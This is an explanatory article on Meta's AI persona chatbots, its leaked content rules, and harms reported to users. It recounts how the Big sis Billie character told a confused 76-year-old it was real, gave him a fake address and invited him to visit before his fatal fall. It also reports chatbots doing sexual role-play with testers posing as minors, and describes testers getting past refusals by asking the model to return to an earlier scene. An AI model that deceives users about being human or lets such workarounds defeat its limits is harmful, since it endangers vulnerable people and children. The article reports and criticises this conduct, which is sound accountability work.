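# Meta's AI persona chatbots and the harms reported to their users

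## How Meta's AI characters work and what its rules allowed

Meta's AI characters are chatbots with their own names, pictures and personalities. People message them on Meta's Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, as they would message friends. Meta launched the first characters in September 2023 and later gave users a tool to build more. In 2025 reporters linked one character to the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man from New Jersey, and found others flirting with teenagers or impersonating celebrities who had not agreed to it. That year, users of a separate product, the Meta AI app, published private conversations, apparently by mistake.

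Much of what the characters wrote resulted from how Meta built them and what its internal rules allowed. The rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", set out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. Reuters obtained a copy and published its findings on 14 August 2025.

### From celebrity characters to AI Studio

Meta announced 28 characters at Connect, its annual product event, in the autumn of 2023. Meta's launch post, *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023), lists 14 played by celebrities and influencers. Tom Brady played Bru, a sports debater, and Kendall Jenner played Billie, a "ride-or-die companion". Each character had a backstory, and the celebrity ones had profiles on Instagram and Facebook. Meta said it cast celebrities and influencers so that talking to the characters would feel like talking to familiar people.

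Meta scrapped its celebrity chatbots, which were unpopular with users, less than a year after launching them. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the decision in the summer of 2024. In a statement included in BusinessGhana's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year*, a Meta spokesperson presented the chatbots as a lesson in how people use AI to connect and create.

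Some of the characters remained after the celebrities' faces were removed, though. Bru's profile now showed an AI-generated man in a football jersey, according to TechRadar's *Meta’s celebrity AI avatars go from celeb status to no-shows*. Billie stayed on Messenger as "Big sis Billie", with a stylised picture of another dark-haired woman. Horwitz (2025) reported in the Reuters article *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that the new version opened its chats with the same words as the old one, introducing itself as the user's "older sister and confidante".

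Other profiles from 2023 stayed up until 3 January 2025. Connor Hayes, a Meta vice president, had just told the *Financial Times* that the company expected AI accounts to exist on its platforms much as human accounts do, with bios and profile pictures. Users went looking for such accounts and found, among others, "Liv", a self-described "proud Black queer momma". They complained about the stereotypes, and some reported that they could not block the accounts. Meta then removed Liv and 27 other personas, according to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025). That count is hard to reconcile with People of Color in Tech's *Meta Deletes AI Characters After Backlash Over Racist Profiles* (2025), which dates the deletion of the celebrity characters to July 2024. Meta probably deleted the celebrity characters first and the remaining profiles later.

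By then the company had moved to characters that users make themselves. It opened AI Studio, the tool for making them, in the United States on 29 July 2024. According to Meta (2024), a user starts from a template or a blank page and chooses a name, personality, tone, avatar and tagline. The user can keep the character private, share it with friends and followers, or let anyone find it. Instagram creators could also build an AI version of themselves to answer messages from fans. A year later Meta's platforms offered thousands of chatbots, most of them built by users. Big sis Billie was unusual because Meta had made it. On 10 August 2026 Meta stopped letting anyone create or edit characters in AI Studio, but existing ones remain active.

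### What a character consists of

Every character runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. When AI Studio opened, the model was Meta's Llama 3.1. The usual way to turn such a model into a character is to put a written description of the character before the conversation, where the user doesn't see it. The model then produces a reply that someone fitting that description would plausibly write.

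A character's creator may write only a few lines of description, and the model improvises the rest, including a past, opinions and feelings about the user. It can also improvise claims to be human. In ordinary writing an older sister is a person who lives somewhere, so a model playing one will readily make up a home and a street address, without anyone at Meta having written them, unless its training discourages that.

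The Meta AI assistant, which the company launched alongside the first characters, is a general-purpose chatbot with no invented persona. People use it to answer questions and make images. It has far more users than the characters, and Zuckerberg said in April 2025 that almost a billion people used it each month. Meta can run the two products separately. When it paused teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026, they could still use the assistant, Communicate reported. The Content Risk Standards covered both products.

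### What the user sees

The most detailed description of the interface comes from Wongbandue's March 2025 chat with Big sis Billie, which his family showed to Reuters. It appeared at the top of his Messenger inbox, just above chats with family and friends in Thailand. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that this placement itself makes a chatbot seem more human because people have learned to treat direct messages as personal space.

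Meta disclosed in two places that the character was AI. A notice at the top of the chat read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The letters "AI" also appeared under the character's name in a smaller font. But the first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and a blue check mark appeared next to the profile picture, which Meta normally uses to show that a profile authentically belongs to a real person or business. The labels would probably have been enough for a user who knows what a chatbot is, but someone who didn't would have had only the small "AI" to go on once the notice was gone. New York has since passed a stricter law that requires chatbots to tell people they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

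### Why Meta wanted companions

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the case for AI companions in April 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants meaningfully more, "something like 15", but gave no source for either figure. He thought in-person relationships were better when people could have them, and that AI would probably not replace them. He also thought the stigma around AI companions would fade as society found the words to explain why they are valuable.

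When Patel asked how to keep such relationships healthy, Zuckerberg answered that ruling things out too early "often cuts off value", and that when a designer thinks a use is bad and the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right. This has some merit as a principle for product design, since companies are often poor judges of what is good for their customers, but it assumes that users understand what the product is.

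Meta also has a plainer commercial motive. It depends on advertising revenue, and the longer people stay on its platforms, the more advertising it can show them. Hayes, quoted by GZERO Media, described the AI accounts as part of an effort to make the platforms "more entertaining and engaging". Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the company's rules reflected the same emphasis on engagement.

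Two of those people said that in meetings with senior executives in 2024, Zuckerberg scolded product managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Both sources are anonymous and Meta had no comment, so their account would be fairly thin evidence on its own.

Internal documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general became public in January 2026, and Reuters reported on them in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg thought companions should be less restricted than the safety teams proposed, under a framework of "choice and non-censorship", though he still wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers. In a March 2024 message quoted by DZRH, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed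 hard for parental controls" but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a "Mark decision".

Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* noted that Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, and Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reported that Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. Still, employees' notes from the time agree with what the two insiders later told a reporter. The claim that Zuckerberg pushed for looser limits seems well supported. These documents don't establish whether he ever saw the particular rules described below.

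### The Content Risk Standards

Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a reprint of the Reuters investigation, describes the standards, which ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them, according to the document. Staff and contractors used them to decide which replies were acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. The standards set an outer limit, and the drafters wrote that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

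Developers rely on people to teach a chatbot a written boundary of this kind. After a model has learned from general text, reviewers grade its replies in sample conversations, and developers train it further to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Meta hired some of its reviewers through two contracting platforms, Outlier and Alignerr. Fortune (2025) relayed the accounts of four of them, who had read chats in which users treated the AI as a friend or romantic partner and sent it selfies and explicit photos.

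If the rules forbid flirtatious replies, reviewers mark them down, and after enough such marks the model flirts less. If the rules list these replies as acceptable, reviewers pass them, and the model keeps whatever tendency it already had. A gap in the rules has much the same effect, because reviewers have no grounds to object. So the standards did not script any particular message and can't prove why a chatbot wrote one, but they show which behaviour Meta had decided not to train away. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, called documents like this some of the best documentation available of how such systems can be expected to behave.

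The passage that drew the most attention made it acceptable "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In sample lines for role-play with a minor, the chatbot led the user to a bed and described kisses and entwined bodies. Another example approved a rapturous compliment on the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. But a chatbot could not describe sexual acts to a child during role-play, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, and it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. As worded, the second limit did not cover teenagers aged 13 to 17, who were old enough to use the product.

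The rules were even looser on accuracy. In one approved example, the chatbot recommends pressing "healing quartz crystals" into the stomach as the usual treatment for advanced colon cancer. The drafters recognised that this was false but allowed it because Meta had no policy requiring information to be accurate. The same rulebook barred the Meta AI assistant from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice with phrases such as "I recommend", so it restricted the wording of medical advice more tightly than its accuracy. The ban on hate speech had a similar exception that allowed the assistant to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

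Horwitz found that the document did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or from proposing to meet in person. For adults who talked to AI characters, this omission was the most consequential part of the document. Meta would not answer his questions about why it let chatbots claim to be real people. The document expressly permitted romantic role-play with adults, so a character could court a user, insist that it was human and suggest a date without breaking any of the document's rules.

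### What Meta changed in August 2025

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions early in August 2025, the company deleted the passages that allowed flirtation and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said those policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. He told the technology site TechCrunch that erroneous notes and annotations had ended up in the document (Bellan, 2025, *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*).

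Meta may well have had a stricter policy elsewhere, but the explanation that the passages were stray annotations is hard to reconcile with what Reuters described. The passages included worked examples and a cut-off at age 13, which suggests that somebody had thought about where to draw the line, and several departments had approved the whole document. Senator Edward Markey noted in a letter to the company that Meta says it keeps children off its platforms, yet the drafters had repeatedly written examples of chatbots talking to them. Even if the passages were a mistake, the document containing them was the one that people training the chatbots had.

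Meta deleted only passages about children. It kept the provisions that allowed its chatbots to give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults, and Stone said it had also not revised other passages that Reuters had raised. He said a wider revision was under way, but the company declined to provide the updated text.

Part of a later version did leak. *Business Insider* obtained guidelines, used by contractors to test Meta's chatbot, on what it may and may not say about child sexual exploitation. ABC Tech's *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation* (repost, 6 October 2025) summarised them. The guidelines are evidence that Meta had written new rules on minors within about two months of the Reuters report, but not that it had forbidden its characters to tell an adult that they were real.

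## The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, died on 28 March 2025, three days after he fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York. He was going to visit Big sis Billie, a Meta AI character that he believed was a young woman and that had sent him its supposed address on Messenger. Meta had stopped using Kendall Jenner's face for the character but kept it running.

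Almost everything publicly known about the case comes from one investigation by Jeff Horwitz of Reuters. He learned of the case from an email claiming "Meta AI killed my relative", according to The New Daily's *How a flirty Meta AI chatbot led to grandfather’s death* (2026). The family gave him interviews and the full chat transcript, which is about a thousand words long. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists his article as the only report in its entry on the case, *Incident 1180* (2025).

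The transcript is the strongest evidence because it records what Wongbandue and the chatbot wrote at the time. The account of his last evening at home relies on his family's memory.

### The conversation

Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family said he never regained the focus he needed to work in a professional kitchen. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Outside his family, his social life was mostly on Facebook, where he stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand.

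Nobody knows how he came across Big sis Billie. His first message to it was the single letter "T", apparently a typo. His daughter Julie told Horwitz that every message the chatbot sent after that was very flirtatious and ended with heart emojis. A more cautiously designed chatbot would have asked him what he wanted before flirting.

Meta's notice about AI-generated messages soon scrolled out of view, which the company could have prevented by pinning it above the chat. The small "AI" label and the blue check mark remained, and someone who only vaguely remembered what the check mark meant could easily have taken it as a sign that the chatbot was a real person.

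Wongbandue seems to have taken the sister persona at face value. He addressed the chatbot as his sister and was the first to suggest a visit, saying she should come to the United States, where he would show her a wonderful time. The invitation was not obviously romantic, but the chatbot asked whether he meant a "sisterly sleepover" or was hinting at something more. According to Horwitz, he never expressed a wish for romantic role-play or initiated physical intimacy in the transcript. Meta's rules permitted romantic role-play with adults. If they had also required the user to ask for it first, this conversation probably would not have turned romantic.

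He then conveyed in garbled messages that he had had a stroke, was confused, and liked her. This was the clearest warning sign in the exchange. Developers can train a chatbot to drop its persona when a user reports something like this, much as they train chatbots to respond to talk of suicide, but Big sis Billie kept flirting. When he wrote that he was not going to die before he met her, the chatbot replied that it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love". That seems to have unsettled him, and he answered that they should wait and see, and meet first.

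The chatbot offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. Wongbandue put off the visit and suggested going to see the chatbot instead. It replied that it was only a 20-minute drive away and could leave its apartment door unlocked for him. Nothing in Meta's Content Risk Standards restricted such proposals. An invented date may be harmless fun for a user who knows it is fiction, but it is hard to see what Meta would have lost by making its characters say that they could not really meet anyone whenever a user started making plans.

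Wongbandue wrote that he was going to have a heart attack and asked the chatbot several times whether it was real. It answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!"

I'd call this the worst failure in the transcript if the chatbot's earlier replies were not so closely tied to it.

Up to this point, the chatbot's replies could be read as role-play. Here the user was sincerely asking whether it was role-play. A model can't always distinguish such a question from part of the role-play, but it was not hard to do so here, because the user had said he was confused and kept asking. The character claimed to be a real person, which Meta's rules did not prohibit.

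He then asked where she lived. The chatbot gave him "123 Main Street, Apartment 404 NYC" and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss when he arrived. The street address is common on sample forms, so the model was probably repeating the most familiar pattern it had learned. A filter to stop characters from giving out home addresses would have been simple to build and might have blocked the message.

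### The evening of 25 March

On the morning of 25 March, Wongbandue began packing to see a friend in New York, a city he hadn't lived in for decades. He brushed off questions about who the friend was. Linda suspected someone was luring him there to rob him. She put him on the phone to Julie, who couldn't talk him out of the trip either. Linda then asked him to help with an errand to the hardware store, had him chat with the neighbours, and finally hid his phone.

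By early evening his son had called the police. Linda said the officers told her they could not keep him at home, but they did talk him into carrying an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in his jacket. The Piscataway police did not respond to questions about this.

Wongbandue left at 8:45 pm, jogging towards the station with a roller bag. His family watched the AirTag move about two miles and stop by a Rutgers University parking lot a little after 9:15. Linda was about to fetch him by car when the AirTag's location jumped to a hospital emergency room in New Brunswick. He had fallen and injured his head and neck, and he wasn't breathing when the ambulance arrived. Doctors restored his pulse 15 minutes later but found that he was brain dead. His family chose to end life support, and the death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck".

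The family did not open his Messenger inbox until the day after the fall. Julie saw at once that Billie was an AI. So while they were trying to keep him at home, they could not tell him that his friend did not exist.

Some retellings have changed the facts. Harrison Dupré's *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot* places the chats on Instagram and says Wongbandue left home on 28 March, the day he died. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* says that the chatbot started the exchange and that he collapsed in a car park near a railway station. In the original report, the chats were on Messenger, he typed first, and he fell near a parking lot on a Rutgers campus. The mistake about who started the exchange matters most because it suggests that Meta's chatbot sought him out, which the transcript doesn't support.

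### Did the chatbot cause his death?

*Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, calls the death a "direct consequence" of the chatbot's outputs, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

The transcript shows that the chatbot told Wongbandue it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. It is a strong inference that these messages prompted the trip, because he said he was visiting a friend in New York, and his family searched his calls and texts and found no one else he might have been going to see.

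It is less certain that he would have stayed at home if the chatbot had told him the truth. Julie thinks that he probably would have:

> "If it hadn't responded 'I am real,' that would probably have deterred him"

His messages support her. He hesitated when the chatbot declared its feelings, and he kept asking whether it was real, so the answer evidently mattered to him. But his wife, his daughter and the police all failed to change his mind that day, and a man in his condition might have misunderstood or forgotten an honest answer. The invitation and the address more clearly contributed to his death, because without them he would have had nowhere to go, whatever he believed about Billie.

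The fall was an accident. No public account explains why he fell, and he could have tripped on some other errand. But the chat helps explain why a 76-year-old was jogging in the dark with a suitcase, which must have raised the risk. A fatal fall was still an unlikely result of the conversation. Some kind of harm was much more likely, because even if he had caught his train, he would have arrived in Manhattan late at night, confused and looking for an apartment that did not exist. The AI Incident Database describes the chatbot as "linked to" the fall and says its outputs reportedly contributed to his decision to travel, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

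Meta declined to comment on the death or to say why it let chatbots initiate romantic conversations. Its only statement about the character was that Billie was not Jenner and did not pretend to be her.

### Reuters' test four months later

Four months after the death, Reuters had a reporter chat with Big sis Billie and other Meta characters, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time and a single transcript could be a freak result. The characters moved from small talk to questions about the user's love life, and routinely proposed themselves as love interests unless the reporter firmly rebuffed them. They often suggested meeting in person without any prompting, and assured the reporter that they were real people. This time Big sis Billie suggested a real place for a date, Blu33, a rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan.

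Horwitz doesn't say how many chats or characters were tested, so the test can't show how often an ordinary user would encounter this behaviour. But the main elements of Wongbandue's conversation recurred with a different user, so a one-off malfunction is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't show that Meta ignored a death it knew about, because no public information establishes when the company learned of the case.

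### Would a clearer label have helped?

Meta did disclose that Billie was an AI, if weakly. State legislators have since tried to make such disclosure stronger, though none of their three main laws on the subject was in force when Wongbandue was chatting:

| State | In force | Main duty towards adult users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | November 2025 | Companion chatbots must tell users they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours as it continues |
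| Maine | September 2025 | A business must give clear notice if its chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human |
| California | January 2026 | A companion chatbot's operator must give clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human |

California also requires reminders every three hours, but only for users the operator knows to be minors. Horwitz reported that Meta had supported federal legislation that would have banned states from regulating AI, but the legislation failed in Congress.

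After the Reuters report, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wrote that Wongbandue's death was "on Meta" and pointed to her state's disclosure rule, according to IBTimes UK. The rule probably would not have saved him, even if it had applied in New Jersey. Messenger already showed a notice at the start of the chat. The chat was only a thousand words long, which takes a few minutes to read, so the rule's three-hour reminder might never have appeared unless he wrote very slowly in one long sitting. By the evening he left, Linda had hidden his phone.

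The Maine and California laws depend on what a reasonable person would believe. That standard is sensible for most consumers but fits badly with a user whose judgement is failing. Even users with sound judgement may not understand the label. When Julie told her mother that Billie was an AI, Linda, a retired nurse with no reported impairment, replied, "It's a what?" She would have learned very little from the label "AI" alone. "This is a computer program and there is nobody to meet" would have been clearer, particularly if it had appeared when the chatbot proposed a meeting.

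A chatbot can undermine even a well-worded label by what it says. Wongbandue took his doubts to Billie, whom he trusted, and Billie in effect told him the label was wrong. An honest answer then would probably have helped him more than any number of labels. The Rithm Project, a nonprofit where the former Meta researcher Alison Lee directs research and design, also addresses chatbots' behaviour in its suggested guidelines, which caution against social chatbots that pretend to be real people, claim a special connection with the user or initiate sexualised interactions. The guidelines are meant for children's products, but Big sis Billie did at least the first two of these things with Wongbandue, who was 76.

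### What has changed for adults

Meta's announced changes have mostly concerned teenagers. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) described controls that let parents turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters. It also said that Meta uses AI to identify users who are probably teenagers, even if they claim to be adults, and places them under the same protections. Meta has announced no comparable effort to recognise adults who are confused or cognitively impaired. That would be harder to do well, and many adults would resent a company guessing at their mental state, but Wongbandue had told the chatbot about his condition himself.

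Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026 but let adults keep using them (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*). A Meta spokesperson said at the time that the company was building a new version for both adults and teenagers, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. Meta does not appear to have announced any rule against a character telling an adult that it is human.

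It is unclear whether Big sis Billie still exists. The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* reported that the character's Instagram profile went offline "after the incident", but Meta may have removed it earlier, along with the other 2023 profiles. The Messenger chatbot was separate from that profile and was still answering Reuters four months after the death.

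Wongbandue's family does not appear to have sued. After a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026, Futurism named OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, but not Meta, as the companies facing wrongful death and consumer safety suits over their chatbots. Without a lawsuit, no court has examined Meta's records of the conversation or tested the family's account. Linda and Julie told Horwitz that they don't oppose AI in general. Linda could see the value of a companion that helped people her age out of depression, but she asked what right Meta had to put romance into it.

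## Celebrity chatbots and sexual conversation with minors

After its celebrity characters of 2023, Meta also paid celebrities, some of them seven figures, to let the Meta AI assistant use their voices. They included the actors Kristen Bell and Judi Dench and the wrestler and actor John Cena. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter who said Meta had assured the performers that it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. Fortune's *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (2025) described the restriction as part of the contracts. The Journal found that the assistant used the voices in such conversations anyway, including with testers posing as teenagers.

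### The Wall Street Journal's tests

Jeff Horwitz, who later reported Wongbandue's death for Reuters, wrote the Journal's article of 26 April 2025. The newspaper began testing the chatbots in January after hearing that Meta staff were worried about them. Over several months, testers posing as users of different ages held hundreds of conversations with the assistant and with user-made AI characters. They registered some Instagram accounts as belonging to 13-year-olds and began some chats by stating their age and school grade.

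The assistant engaged in sexual role-play with the 13-year-olds' accounts and routinely worked the user's age into the story. In Cena's voice, it did the same with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. It often refused at first or steered the scene towards something innocent, such as building a snowman, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the previous scene. Such refusals are weak because the earlier scene remains in the text that the model is continuing.

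Most of the user-made characters that Meta recommended as "popular" would enter sexual scenarios with adults. Some of the characters claimed to be minors. One, which described itself as a high school student, told a reporter in Oakland that it was from Oakland too and proposed meeting at a real café within six blocks of him.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman said the use described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". He had a point about frequency. The testers were looking for failures and the Journal gave no overall failure rate, so nobody can tell from these tests how many real teenagers had such conversations. Meta could work this out from its records, but the spokesman cited no figures.

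The word "hypothetical" is much harder to defend. A 13-year-old's account and an opening message that states the user's age are not contrived, and a curious teenager could easily think of asking to return to an earlier scene. A Meta employee had also written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even if the user claimed to be 13.

After the Journal shared its findings, Meta created a version of the assistant for teenagers' accounts that would not go beyond kissing, and sharply limited explicit audio in the licensed voices. These limits depended mainly on the age registered to the account, so they did little for a teenager who had signed up with a false birth date. In tests shortly before publication, the assistant still often allowed sexual role-play with users who said in the chat that they were underage. Some characters that had claimed to be minors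 began calling themselves "ageless", but one posing as a schoolgirl was still available two months after the Journal had sent Meta transcripts of its chats.

The Journal's sources traced the behaviour to Meta's decision to exempt romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Meta made the exemption after contestants at the 2023 hacker conference Defcon found its chatbot harder to provoke than its rivals but more boring, and Zuckerberg was upset that the team was playing it too safe. Staff warned that the exemption would let minors use sexual role-play and let adults use it with characters posing as minors. Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to limit companion chatbots to older teenagers. Late in 2024, after senior executives had joined the lobbying, he approved barring teenagers' registered accounts from user-made characters. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted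 safeguards.

### Celebrity chatbots made without permission

Bell, Dench and Cena had agreed to lend Meta their voices. In August 2025, however, Reuters found dozens of flirtatious chatbots that borrowed the name and appearance of stars who had not agreed to it, among them Selena Gomez, Anne Hathaway, Scarlett Johansson and Taylor Swift. Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reports that, over several weeks of testing, the chatbots often claimed to be the real actor or singer, routinely made sexual advances and often invited the tester to meet them.

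When a tester asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots of adult celebrities generated photorealistic sexualised images. Users had also made public chatbots of child celebrities, and one chatbot of a 16-year-old film actor generated a lifelike and inappropriate picture of him. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company's tools should not have created intimate images of the adults or any pictures of child celebrities. Like the Journal, Reuters didn't say how many conversations it held. That limitation matters less for the images, because even one proves that Meta's safeguards could fail.

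The invitations could also endanger the celebrities. Two of the Swift chatbots invited a tester to the singer's home in Nashville. A fan who accepted would be looking for Swift's real house, unlike Wongbandue, who set out for an apartment that did not exist. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, pointed out that stalkers already threaten stars and that some fans might form a romantic attachment to a chatbot that claims to be a star.

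A product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made those two Swift chatbots. She had also made one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton and several sexualised characters that weren't based on celebrities. Figures displayed by her chatbots indicated that users had interacted with them more than 10 million times. That total covers all her chatbots and counts interactions rather than people. Stone said she had created them for product testing, but a test with millions of public interactions is hard to distinguish from a launch, and AI Studio let people keep a character private.

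Who built a chatbot matters because US law usually treats a company's own content differently from its users' content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Meta could argue that a user who builds a Swift chatbot has chosen the name, picture and personality, and that Meta merely hosts the result. This argument is weaker than it would be for an ordinary fake profile, because Meta's own model writes the replies and generates the images. It is weaker still for the employee's chatbots. If she made them as part of her job, Meta also supplied the personas and can't easily claim that nobody responsible for the product knew about them.

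Meta removed the employee's chatbots shortly after Reuters began trying them. It deleted about a dozen of the celebrity chatbots just before the story appeared, and Stone declined to comment on the removals.

### The right of publicity and the parody label

The celebrities' most obvious legal claim is the right of publicity, a person's right under many states' laws to control commercial use of their name and likeness. No general federal law grants this right, and SAG-AFTRA has been pushing for a federal law against AI copies of people's voices and likenesses.

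Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that California forbids appropriating a person's name or likeness for commercial advantage but makes an exception for work that is entirely new. The state's Supreme Court explained the exception in a 2001 case about T-shirts with a drawing of the Three Stooges. An artist may use a celebrity's likeness as raw material for something that is mainly the artist's own expression, but may not simply sell the likeness.

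Meta could argue that its chatbots produce new dialogue in every conversation. Lemley doubted that this would be enough, because the chatbots simply use the stars' images. That seems right for a chatbot that claims to be Taylor Swift, which users presumably choose because they want to talk to her.

Stone said Meta's policies prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters that Meta had labelled as parodies. Reuters found that many of the chatbots had the label and some did not. A parody usually makes fun of its subject or comments on it, and flirting with users in a singer's name does neither. The label also did little good if the chatbot claimed to be the real person.

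He blamed the images of celebrities in lingerie on poor enforcement of policies that already prohibited them. That may explain the images, but it doesn't explain the flirting or the claims to be real, because Meta's Content Risk Standards permitted romantic role-play with adults and did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be human. If the impersonation policy was meant to prevent such claims, Meta had left it out of the document its reviewers used. Poor enforcement also seems an incomplete explanation because a product leader in Meta's AI division made some of the chatbots herself.

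The performers who licensed their voices would have a simpler complaint, that Meta broke a promise to them. Disney demanded that Meta stop misusing its intellectual property after the assistant, in Bell's voice, talked about romantic encounters as Princess Anna, the character she plays in *Frozen*. When Reuters published its story, Hathaway was considering her response, and representatives of Swift, Johansson and Gomez had either declined to comment or not replied.

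### What teenagers can still use

At the end of August 2025, two weeks after Reuters revealed that Meta's rules had allowed "romantic or sensual" talk with children, the company announced interim limits. It said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or to have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It would also restrict teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity. That restriction is hard to reconcile with the Journal's report that Zuckerberg had already approved blocking teenagers' accounts from user-made characters. Either Meta had not fully carried out that decision or it had since relaxed it.

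Meta had promised parental controls in October 2025. On 23 January 2026 it went further and said that teenagers worldwide would lose access to its AI characters "in the coming weeks", until a new version with parental controls was ready, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). The pause applies to anyone who gave Meta a teenage birth date and, according to Mosseri and Wang, to people who say they are adults but whom Meta suspects of being teenagers.

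Teenagers do not appear to have regained access by early December 2026. Meta has not announced the new version, and the protections it has introduced since the pause mostly concern the assistant, which teenagers can still use. The assistant role-played with 13-year-olds' accounts in the Journal's tests, so the pause alone would not have prevented the most serious results. Preventing those depends on the limits Meta has put on the assistant.

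In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents when a teenager's conversation with the assistant suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. An AI system flags the conversation and a person reviews it before Meta sends an alert, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). The alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services when a user seemed to be in immediate danger.

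On 5 October 2026 Meta extended parental supervision to the Meta AI app. Parents who turn it on can see which topics their teenager has asked about in the past seven days, but not the conversations. Meta had added similar tools in April for the assistant inside its other apps, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). Parents can also choose a stricter "Limited Content" setting. According to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026), the new tools are global.

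Hiding the conversations gives teenagers some privacy, which is reasonable, especially for those with questions they can't safely ask at home. But a list of topics would probably not have alerted a parent to what the Journal found. It might show that a teenager had asked about relationships without showing that the assistant had turned the conversation sexual. The stricter setting is more useful against that, provided the parent has set up supervision and the teenager uses the supervised account.

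### Official inquiries and the New Mexico case

State officials responded to the Journal's article within weeks. On 27 May 2025 the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), Alan Wilson, and the attorney general's offices of 27 other states sent Meta six questions. They asked whether Meta had removed safeguards to allow sexual role-play, whether minors could still use the role-play, and whether Meta would end it. The letter takes its account of the chatbots' behaviour from the Journal, so it isn't separate evidence of that behaviour.

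In August 2025, the Reuters report on Meta's rules prompted Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri to open an inquiry into whether Meta's AI products harmed children and whether the company had misled the public about its safeguards. Forty-four attorneys general also responded that month with a letter warning Meta and other AI companies not to sexualise children. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The commission can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

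New Mexico's lawsuit over child safety on Meta's platforms produced stronger evidence about the company's decisions. Internal messages that attributed the lack of parental controls to Zuckerberg matched what the Journal's sources had described nine months before the messages became public. Horwitz reported the main investigations for both the Journal and Reuters, so the messages are valuable because they show that the account does not depend on his sources alone. They also partly support Meta's denial, since they show that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers.

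In March 2026 a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set penalties of $375 million, according to Gioino (2026) in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. A judge added $567 million in August after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance. Both amounts concern child safety on Meta's platforms generally, so neither was specifically for what its chatbots did.

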